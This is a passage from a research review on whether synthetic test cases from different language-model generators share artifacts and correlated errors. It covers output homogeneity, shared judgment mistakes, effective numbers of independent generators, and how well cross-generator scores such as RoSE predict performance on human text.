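Some similarity remains, since between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of the pairs did, but those were pairs of answers from the same model. The comparison is therefore better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models resemble one another.

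The count of 8 models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

The biggest gap in the dispute is the lack of human answers. In the original data, the 43 models agreed strongly, with 90% of their metaphors for time including a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human preference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Likewise, if every generator gives its urgent chest patients pain that spreads to the arm, that pattern is an artifact only to the extent that real patients are different.

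### A comparison with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. They measured how far apart the answers were within each group, where a distance of 0 meant identical content.

| Task | Between two models | Between two people |
|---|---|---|
| list uses for a household object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
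| write a chain of associated words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| name ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| household object, one-word uses only | 0.71 | 0.85 |

People and models did the same tasks, so answering the same request does not explain why the models were more alike than the people on every task. The last row counts only one-word uses, because models might look similar just by phrasing their lists in the same way. This halved the difference between models and people, from 0.28 to 0.14. Phrasing may therefore explain part of the original difference, although distances between very short texts are not strictly comparable with distances between longer ones.

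Wenger and Kenett also compared five Llama models. The average distance between these models was 0.441, against 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. In this test, using models from different developers added almost no variety of ideas, although recognisable style differs a great deal between developers.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and inventing uses for a fork is a very different task from writing a patient summary. Expert cases also need a human baseline written by experts. Doctors learn the same conventions for writing notes, so their summaries probably vary less than the answers of 102 members of the public.

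### Which features models share

An embedding gives one number for a whole text and cannot show which features two models have in common. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured 25 features separately, in answers by 18 models to 279 open-ended requests. For each feature, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same request by the same model (D_intra) and by different models (D_inter). They also calculated it for random pairs of answers, whatever the request or the model (D_random). They combined the three in a normalised similarity:

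N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

N is 1 when another model's answer is no further from the first model's answer than the first model's own second answer is, and 0 when it is as far away as a random answer.

| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overall content (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
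| mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| exact wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| opening formula | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| closing formula | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". That fits the table, but the N of 0.905 for overall content is high in large part because the random pairs used as a baseline mostly concern unrelated topics. Jiang and colleagues used the same undemanding baseline. Without it, answers by two different models are 74% further apart in content than two answers by one model. Qiu and colleagues advise treating N as a relative ranking, and publish the raw distances for that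 reason.

N is easiest to interpret as a measure of whether a feature depends on the request or on the model. An answer's content depends on the request and changes little when another model answers, whereas the way it opens and closes depends on the model, whatever the request. A cross-generator test is therefore good at exposing artifacts in openings, closings and headings, but these are also the easiest to remove, since a developer can prescribe a layout or delete the first and last lines. Artifacts in the content are harder to remove, and a new generator given the same specification is more likely to repeat them.

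The study also followed five families of open models, with one release from each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From 2024 to 2026, each model's own answers became more like one another on 17 of the 22 features that changed measurably, while different models' answers grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between models rose by 169% for closing formulas and by about 10% for sentence-by-sentence content, but it fell by 10% for embeddings, so anyone who looked only at embeddings would have concluded that the models were converging.

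In a separate check, eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the sentence-by-sentence measure (0.61) than with the embeddings (0.42). A tester choosing dissimilar generators should therefore not rely on embeddings alone. The trends are less certain, because model size and architecture also changed between releases, and the study left out the largest commercial models.

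### What detectors of machine-written text add

Detectors offer another way to look for features that model families share, since their training data includes human text. If a detector trained on several families recognises text from a family it has never seen, that text must have features that also distinguished the earlier families' text from human writing.

*LLMTrace* is a collection of English and Russian texts by people and 38 language models. Leaving a model family out of the detector's training changed its F1 on text by one of that family's models only slightly, from 0.839 to 0.828 for DeepSeek, from 0.811 to 0.809 for Mistral and from 0.872 to 0.877 for Llama. The machine-written texts had been matched to the human ones in topic and approximate length and stripped of Markdown formatting, so the detector could not rely on differences in these features.

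The DeepSeek result is the weakest of the three because the test model was a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's outputs, and the training data still included text from other Qwen models. All the generators also used the same library of prompts, so some of the shared marks may come from the prompts. The marks are not universal either, since in a related task, identifying which parts of a text were machine-written, the detectors did much worse on text from small, older models than on text from recent commercial ones.

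Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, used a design closer to a transfer matrix. They trained each detector on text by one model, for one type of document and one style of prompt, then tested it with one of the three changed. To test transfer between models, they scored each detector on text by all seven models in the study. They had first deleted stock phrases such as "Certainly!", section titles and bullet points.

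Xia and colleagues' detectors were almost perfect under the conditions they were trained on, but their accuracy fell substantially under other conditions. The researchers then checked whether 80 linguistic features could explain when the detectors succeeded or failed. Shifts in verb tense, pronouns or the passive voice were associated with lower accuracy in some settings, but no single feature explained the results in every setting.

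The two results are compatible. A detector trained on one model's text can succeed by learning patterns specific to that model, which help less on text from other models, while a detector trained on dozens of models does better by learning what their text has in common. The same probably applies to a model that learns to judge cases. Training it on a mixture of generators dilutes the artifacts specific to each generator, such as "of note" in the invented clinic, but not the artifacts that the generators share. A mixed training set can therefore improve the transfer score without making the model any better on real patients.

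*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives an idea of the marks that models share, because it compares revisions of the same human drafts. Three language models revised people's essays, and all changed the grammar in the same direction. Their versions had 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. When people revised the essays themselves, the share of each word class typically changed by less than 5%. The models' changes were nearly as large when they were asked for only minimal edits.

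### Why a common mark need not predict the label

A detector separates machine-written text from human text, while the clinic's model separates urgent patients from routine ones. If 90% of synthetic summaries contain a certain construction and only 10% of real ones do, a detector can classify 90% of texts correctly using that construction alone. But like any fingerprint, the construction helps the clinic's model only if it is more common under one label than the other.

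A difference in length is enough to make it so. Suppose each sentence by any generator has a 10% chance of containing a participial clause, such as "clutching his chest". If urgent summaries have ten sentences and routine ones have four, the shares with at least one such clause are

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

A rule based only on this construction would then be right about 65% of the time on every generator's cases. Checking how often the construction occurs per sentence wouldn't reveal the problem, because the generators use it at the same rate for both kinds of patient.

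The detector results show that different model families leave many of the same marks in their writing, and these could act as shared artifacts. To find out whether any of these marks predict urgency, a tester has to count them separately under each urgency label.

### Possible cause: overlapping training text

Developers first train a *base model* to continue text. They use enormous collections of text, mostly web pages, which overlap between developers. They then train the model further to make it an assistant. If different models' outputs are already similar before this second stage, the similarity is more likely to come from the first.

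*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested this on three base models from different developers. Each model completed a metaphor about each of five topics 100 times. With a plain prompt, the metaphors varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's answer might, each model produced certain metaphors clearly more often than others.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
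|---|---|---|---|
| time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

All three agreed on doubt and language, and their favourites for hope all involve light. Two agreed on time, and none agreed on nostalgia. This is decent evidence that models share some preferences before developers train them as assistants.

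It is weaker evidence about the web text itself. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the training data, and a preliminary check suggested that the frequency of comparisons in that data cannot alone predict which one a model prefers. Recent web text also contains many chatbot answers. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 had seen more assistant-style text than the other models, because it needed less prompting to settle on favourite comparisons. Agreement between base models could therefore come from human writing or from the output of earlier models.

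A base model cannot follow instructions and usually needs a few examples to write something usable. In this experiment, giving the models three well-known metaphors as examples also made their answers converge, so using a base model may not give a tester a more independent generator.

### Possible cause: instruction and preference training

The second stage usually begins with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rate more highly. Developers aim for similar qualities, such as helpfulness and a clear structure, so this stage could make their models write alike.

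The best evidence comes from comparing a base model with its own tuned version, since both learned from the same web text. Reinhart and colleagues made this comparison by having six models continue 500-word passages written by people. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations, such as "the development of" for "developing", 1.5 to 2 times as often. The Llama base models imitated human text better than their tuned versions did. Tuning therefore looks like an important cause of these grammatical patterns.

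Tuning seems to strengthen a model's existing preferences for certain ideas more than it creates new ones. Fortier and colleagues trained a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics. The tuned model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five. Adding one example that used the favourite raised its share of the answers to between 48% and 92%. One example with a comparison to food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect on any topic. For time, the food comparison took hold only when it appeared five to seven times in the training data.

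Their experiment used one model of 8 billion parameters and far fewer examples than a commercial developer would, so it is weak evidence of what large-scale tuning can do. They also followed two series of models through full assistant training. Each model's answers were already very alike after instruction tuning, and later stages made them only a little more similar.

Preference training may matter more for similarity between models. When Qiu and colleagues compared the same two series, the embedding distance between different models' answers fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training, and to 0.164 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the models grew further apart in their use of headings and their opening and closing formulas. However, the Allen Institute for AI built both series, and similar preference data could explain part of the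 convergence. Models from unrelated developers might converge less.

Newer training methods have not brought models closer to human variety, at least in news writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote longer sentences than both older models and journalists, but with a narrower range of grammatical constructions and vocabulary. A generator with a narrow range gives a model more regular patterns to learn, but the narrow ranges of two generators may not be the same.

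### Possible cause: training on other models' outputs

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, because it is cheaper than human text. The DeepSeek version of Qwen in the *LLMTrace* experiment is a publicly documented example. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data contamination and shared data pipelines as possible reasons for the similarity they found, but they tested neither.

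A model can pick up another model's habits by training on its answers, as copies of Qwen did when Sun and colleagues trained them on answers by Llama and Gemma. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which other models often mistake for Claude, may be commercial examples. The failed food metaphors suggest that a few outputs in the training data make little difference, but developers who train on another model's answers use thousands or millions of them.

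It is harder to say how much of the similarity between today's models comes from this, because most developers do not publish their training data. It would also be difficult to separate from the other two causes, because a model trained on Claude's answers picks up preferences that Claude may have learned from the web or during its own tuning.

If two model families write similar cases because one learned from the other, a tester can replace one of them with an unrelated family. But if both were trained on the same web text or toward the same idea of a good answer, another commercial model will probably have the same habits.

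### Shared wording and shared case design

Cases can differ in wording but share a design, which is the content the generator chooses, such as which symptoms the patient has, how many of them point to the diagnosis and what else the summary mentions. For example, two summaries with no sentence in common can both describe a man in his sixties with crushing chest pain, sweating and a numb left arm.

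Three design habits could easily become shared artifacts in synthetic expert cases:

- *Textbook presentations.* If every urgent heart patient has all the classic signs, a model can learn to require several of them. It will then miss the real patient who has only nausea and an aching jaw.
- *One planted flaw.* If each flawed document contains a single error in an otherwise sound text, a model can learn to look for the sentence that does not fit. This will not help with a paper whose errors are consistent with one another, or with one that leaves out an essential control.
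- *No irrelevant detail.* If a summary mentions chest pain only when it matters, the words alone are enough to predict urgency. Real notes also say that a patient denies chest pain, or that his father had it.

Any of these can come from the prompt, because a request for an urgent heart case tends to get a clear example from every generator. Paraphrasing the cases would not help either, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the same symptoms.

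The evidence that models share wording is much more direct than the evidence that they design cases alike. Qiu and colleagues measured vocabulary, grammar and layout, but their content measures compare whole answers or sentences and would not show how many symptoms support a diagnosis. The studies of metaphors and household objects come closer to measuring design because they compare the ideas that models choose. Proebsting and Poliak's work also comes closer, since it found that language models and crowd workers used similar methods to make a sentence false. In medicine, *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* warns of a drift towards average cases but does not measure how far several generators drift in the same direction.

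Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of the metaphors could be adapted to measure it. They labelled what each answer compared time to and calculated the effective number of comparisons,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of comparison i. Three equally common comparisons give an effective number of 3, and less even shares give a lower one. In answers that offered a single metaphor, a river accounted for 85% and the effective number was only 1.9.

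Doctors at the invented clinic could label each urgent chest patient's presentation. Suppose 80% of the synthetic patients have the classic presentation and two others account for 10% each. The effective number is again 1.9. If real patients have five presentations, with shares of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the effective number for them is 4.4. Calculating this number for each generator, and checking whether the same presentation is always the most common, would show how far the generators share a design. To compare the synthetic patients with real ones, the clinic would need some real notes, or at least published figures on how such patients present.

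Asking for less typical cases may help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts in five ways, for example by asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés. Under the strongest versions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. A developer who wants atypical patients would do better to specify each case's presentation than to ask the generator for variety.

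## Do different model families also make the same mistakes of judgment?

Model families can share medical mistakes as well as writing habits. If generators A and B both label an urgent condition as routine, learning that mistake will raise a model's score when it is trained on A's cases and tested on B's.

Suppose a tenth of the invented clinic's patients had a sudden, severe headache that has since eased. Doctors see these patients the same day, because such a headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Both generators use them as examples of routine patients. Choosing the label first does not prevent this, since the generator still decides what a routine patient looks like. Now take two models that are each right about 90% of all other patients. One has learned the generators' view of these headaches and the other has learned the doctors' view. Their accuracies, in percent, are:

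| View of the headaches | A's cases | B's cases | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| the generators' | 91 | 91 | 81 |
| the doctors' | 81 | 81 | 91 |

Neither model performs worse when the generator changes, so the developer would choose the first one. This mistake is harder to find than an artifact because nothing is wrong with the writing. Paraphrasing a case faithfully leaves the wrong label in place, and a checker from a third model family helps only if it judges these headaches differently.

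The available evidence on shared mistakes comes from models that answer questions or grade work. These results are only a rough guide to case generators, because a model might write a sound case about a condition it misjudges when asked, or the reverse.

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

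Kim and colleagues then estimated which pairs of models agree most on errors. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, while agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the effects were about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. A tester who picks the most capable model from each of several developers may therefore get generators whose mistakes overlap more than most.

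In a third dataset, which is closer to expert judgment, twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 CV-job pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Any oddity in the human ratings would count as an error shared by both models, which pushes this figure up.

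Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, when a developer uses a second model to check the labels of synthetic cases, that model can accept a wrong label if it makes the same mistake.

The pattern appears in law too. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal specialists had reviewed. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It is unclear how the researchers calculated this average. If a question that only one model missed counts as full agreement, the 87% is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%.

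A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, above the average model's 0.746 but below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models. If all questions were equally hard and the models' errors were unrelated, a majority of 15 models of average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The vote fell far short of that, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

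### Forecasts and legal standards

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742, averaging 0.771. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.781.

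This correlation exaggerates how far the models share mistaken views. If two forecasters answer roughly 50% to every question because the outcomes are unpredictable, both will be about 50 points too low when the event happens and 50 points too high when it does not. Their errors will correlate almost perfectly even if neither holds a mistaken view. But unpredictability does not explain why all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 points on average.

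Spiro suggests that the models inherited such biases from people. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters overestimated in roughly the same subject areas as the models later did (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five areas). *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) raises the same possibility in medicine, where a model trained on doctors' writing may absorb the shortcuts that mislead doctors. It also warns that doctors and models can make errors with the same name, such as fixing on a first impression, without failing on the same patients. If they do fail on the same patients, a doctor who reviews the synthetic cases could approve some of the wrong labels.

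Many legal judgments have no outcome to check against. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from six developers to name a legally reasonable quantity in 25 situations, such as how long police should take over a traffic stop. They put the same questions to 500 members of the public, about half of whom gave a reasonable quantity and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked the public's, but on most questions they were more tightly clustered. Nearly every model said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering. On several questions the models also leaned towards the government or companies:

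| Reasonable amount (median) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| days of detention before deporting an immigrant | 10 | 90 |
| weeks of waiting for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| months an employer can bar a former employee from competing | 6 | 12 |
| share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Suppose several generators write cases about detention and label each one "reasonable" or "unreasonable". The typical model would label a 45-day detention reasonable, while the typical respondent would consider it unreasonable. A student model trained on one generator's cases would learn the models' standard, and every other generator's cases would follow that same standard.

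Whether that is a mistake depends on whose judgment the developer wants. Patel and colleagues compared the models with lay people on questions that have no single correct answer. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, so the models may have been repeating a rule that a lawyer would also cite. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to predict what a jury would think than to one who wants to predict what a lawyer would say.

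### Other reasons for agreement

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the majority of people on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models' majority vote was also 22 points less accurate than Kohli's simulation of independent voting. Kohli checked whether the models failed together simply because some items are hard. Adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% when the items were divided into finer groups. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a model.

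Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. They measured each item's difficulty by how often weaker models got it wrong. Controlling for difficulty barely changed the error correlation between pairs of six leading models on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

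Wrong reference labels are a bigger concern with such accurate models. Suppose two models are each truly right 95% of the time with independent errors, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both models will usually be marked wrong on that 3%. Their measured accuracy is then 92.3% each, and their errors correlate at 0.33. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 91% to 93% in the first of these datasets, with an average error correlation of 0.56. A few bad labels could therefore explain a good part of that correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly affected the correlation, but they tested much weaker models, whose own errors far outnumber the bad labels.

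Models can also choose the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the other wrong options. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two silly ones, models that fail will mostly pick the plausible one. Better models may be more likely to rule out the silly options, which would help explain why agreement on errors rises with accuracy. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) supports this indirectly by showing that 189 models could be ranked by ability almost as well from their wrong answers alone as from all their answers.

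In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for attractive wrong options. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The remaining excess agreement was around 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the expected amount and 1 is the maximum. The correction still assumes that whether one model fails on a question is unrelated to whether the other does, so part of this excess may come from some questions being hard for both models.

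*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026), a workshop paper on why groups of questions tend to be right or wrong together, is the most sceptical account. When one small model answered the same questions many times, such groups appeared only if all the questions in a round shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill followed the letter of the correct option. When the options were moved to new letters, the pattern changed to match. Much of it depended on Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. A marginal pattern remained when an answer counted as correct only if the model was right in all four arrangements of the options. Ali traced it to a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

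Ali's result is a good reason to shuffle the options before measuring shared errors. It does not overturn Kim and colleagues' finding about which wrong options the models chose, because Ali looked only at whether each answer was right. Ali's analysis also covered only 500 questions and might have missed a weaker pattern. In simulations, the test detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

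The cause of a shared error matters less in a cross-generator test than these disputes suggest. If every generator mislabels the headaches because they are hard to judge, a model that has learned the mistake still scores well. The same happens with unstated conventions, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists among the possible causes of shared grading errors. A clinic may have its own rule for a condition, and no generator can follow a rule that is missing from the prompt. Other causes should not carry over to these tests. Generators that write cases don't choose among lettered answers, so they can't share a preference for a particular letter. Some of the hardest Colombian questions were also unfair for reasons specific to that exam. Two were about a document that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

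### How many independent generators does a tester have?

If errors overlap, three generators provide less evidence than three independent ones. Suppose the errors of n generators all have the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent generators,

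m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is a standard formula from survey sampling. With r = 0 the effective number is n, and with r = 1 it is 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so adding generators cannot raise it above that limit.

The table applies the formula to correlations between models from different developers. *SynthAVE*, a 2026 study, used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check synthetic labels for online shopping. Kohli's average also includes two pairs of models from the same family.

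| Source of the correlation | r | Three count as | Ten count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro: forecasts | 0.771 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models as judges | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| Kohli: nine models as judges | 0.391 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.56 |
| *SynthAVE*: judges from different families | 0.34 | 1.79 | 2.46 | 2.94 |

Spiro gives about 1.3 as the effective number for three forecasters, but that figure is the upper limit for any number of forecasters. None of these correlations comes from writing cases, and the forecasting correlation is probably the least suitable because it includes events that nobody could predict. The right value for medical or legal generators could lie outside the range of these correlations.

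The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. In Kohli's panel the correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, but a method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same effective number for the nine models (2.16 instead of 2.18). A panel can still be useful if its effective number is close to 1. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* have an effective number of about 2.6, yet together they were more accurate than any one of them.

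What a tester most needs to know is how often a second generator would expose the first one's mistake. If each generator mislabels a share p of conditions, and A mislabels a particular one, the chance that B mislabels it too is

p + r(1 − p).

With p = 10% and independent errors, this chance is 10%, so B would expose 90% of A's mistakes. With Kohli's correlation, the chance rises to 45% and B would expose only 55% of them. With the correlation of 0.56 for leading models, it rises to 60% and B would expose only 40%. Testing a classifier on several other generators' texts, as *RoSE* does, may therefore catch fewer wrong labels than the number of generators suggests.

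Choosing generators of different ability may help more than adding another leading one. In Hossain and colleagues' first dataset, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of models from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so many of the new disagreements came from their mistakes. A tester would need an expert to settle them.

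Choosing generators whose answers differ in meaning may not reduce their shared errors. Tieman and Markou found about the same excess of shared errors in the pairs of models whose open-ended answers were most alike in meaning as in the pairs whose answers were least alike. When they measured similarity by file compression instead, the excess was about half as large in the least similar pairs as in the most similar ones. This measure compresses two models' answers together, because text with common patterns takes up less space, and then adjusts for which characters each model uses. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

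## Does a good cross-generator score predict performance on human cases?

The largest study of this question found that cross-generator scores are a fairly good guide to which generator to train on, but a much weaker guide to how well the trained model will do on human-written text. The tasks in that study were also simpler than those that require expert judgment.

### Choosing a generator by its transfer scores

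*RoSE* (round-robin synthetic data evaluation) is a method for choosing a generator when there is no human test set. Its developers compared six open models: two from the Llama 3 family, two from Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 14B and Magistral Small. Each model wrote 100 texts per label in eleven languages, including English, Telugu and Welsh, for three tasks, which were identifying a text's sentiment, its topic, or what a user wants from a virtual assistant.

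For each of the 33 combinations of task and language, they trained a small classifier on one generator's texts, scored it on the other five generators' texts and averaged the five F1 scores. They did this ten times for every generator and picked the generator with the highest average. Then they scored the same classifiers on human-labelled text to see which generator was best there.

The method picked the best generator in 20 of the 33 combinations. Always choosing the largest model was right in 12, and a random choice would be right in five or six. The method's mistakes were also small. Averaged over all 33 combinations, the chosen generator's classifier scored 0.76 points of F1 below the best one on human text, or about 1.9 points for each of the 13 misses. The average gap was 2.52 points when always choosing the largest model and about 4.6 when choosing at random.

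The correlation between cross-generator scores and F1 on human text averaged about 0.6, but the rank correlation was only mildly positive. This suggests that the scores were more useful for identifying bad generators than for ranking good ones. For Hebrew topics, training on Qwen's texts gave an F1 of 46.6 on human text, while the other five generators gave between 63 and 73. For English topics, the top three generators were within 0.3 points. A developer choosing between several leading models to write English case notes may therefore get less help from the method than the averages suggest.

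The *RoSE* score also has a small bias. It is the average of one row of the transfer matrix, leaving out the generator's own test set. In terms of the four-part sum used earlier to separate the transfer gap from difficulty, and ignoring any bonus between sibling models, it equals

mean + training-set quality + average difficulty of the other generators' tests.

An easy test set therefore raises the score of every generator except the one that wrote it. With six generators, a test set that is 10 points easier than the rest adds 2 points to the average of each of the other five. Fitting the four-part sum to the whole matrix would remove this bias.

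### Adding more test generators

The developers also tried using fewer test generators, drawn at random. With three, the method chose better than the largest-model rule, and its choices improved as they added more. With only two, this pattern did not hold, especially for virtual-assistant requests. The developers attribute this to unlucky draws, since two odd test sets can skew an average, and recommend using at least three.

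They interpret the improvement as a closer approximation to human performance. A more cautious interpretation is that averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual test sets. It cannot cancel patterns that all the generators share, just as adding generators with correlated errors cannot raise their effective number above a limit.

### The ten human examples

Every prompt in the main experiment included ten human-written examples of the label. When the developers removed them, classifiers lost an average of 8.45 points of F1 on human text. The cross-generator scores also became less useful for choosing a generator: they still worked better than choosing at random, but worse than three simpler measures. For these tasks, having a few real examples mattered more than having the right generator, since choosing a generator at random lowered performance by only about 4.6 points.

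The developers' explanation is that the examples make the synthetic text more like human text, so the other generators' texts become a better substitute for a human test set. This is plausible, because without examples a classifier can score well by learning what the generators have in common, whether or not people write that way. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same tasks and languages, also provides some support. Adding ten examples in the target language to prompts that already described the label raised F1 on human text by 4.6 points for virtual-assistant requests, 2.5 for topics and 4.4 for sentiment.

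But neither result shows that the text became more human in style. Examples also clarify what a label covers, which would improve the training data even if the style stayed the same. A tester could separate the two effects by first having another language model paraphrase the examples, which would keep most of the information about the label but remove much of the human style.

The examples also came from the same datasets as the human test texts, so they may have pulled the synthetic text towards one dataset's habits more than towards human writing in general. The German sentiment data, for example, is mostly about transport and infrastructure, so ten examples from it would lead a generator to write about trains. If the invented clinic borrowed ten urgent and ten routine summaries from a hospital, its synthetic summaries could likewise reflect that hospital's patients and note-writing conventions.

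### A correct ranking can hide a large drop

Choosing a generator only requires the scores to be in the right order, but certifying that a model has learned the judgment requires knowing how well it does on real cases. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *EvalBuilder* for cheap benchmarks meant to replace expensive ones, since a benchmark can preserve the order of the models while shifting or compressing their scores. They measure the shift by the average difference between the two benchmarks' scores, and the compression by the ratio of the scores' standard deviations.

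Suppose three generators supply training cases for the clinic, with these accuracies in percent:

| Training generator | Average on other generators' cases | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 |
| B | 86 | 60 |
| C | 82 | 58 |

The correlation is perfect and the developer would rightly choose A, although none of the three models is good enough to use. But the synthetic scores are 26 points too high on average and double the apparent differences between generators.

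The *RoSE* results show a milder version of this. For comparison, Anikina and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on 100 human texts per label. The table shows F1 on human text, averaged over the eleven languages, using whichever of the six generators did best in each language.

| Task | Best generator's texts | Human texts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtual-assistant requests | 87.3 | 92.8 | 5.5 |
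| topic | 75.6 | 84.0 | 8.4 |
| sentiment | 74.7 | 78.3 | 3.6 |

Even with a perfect choice of generator, classifiers trained on synthetic text would have scored an average of 5.8 points below those trained on human text, far more than the 0.76 points lost by choosing an imperfect generator. Human text gave the better classifier in 31 of the 33 combinations. The figures come from two papers whose training details may differ slightly, so small differences mean little. The results ranged from a 14.6-point shortfall for Swahili sentiment to a 3.5-point gain for German sentiment, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction to a synthetic score.

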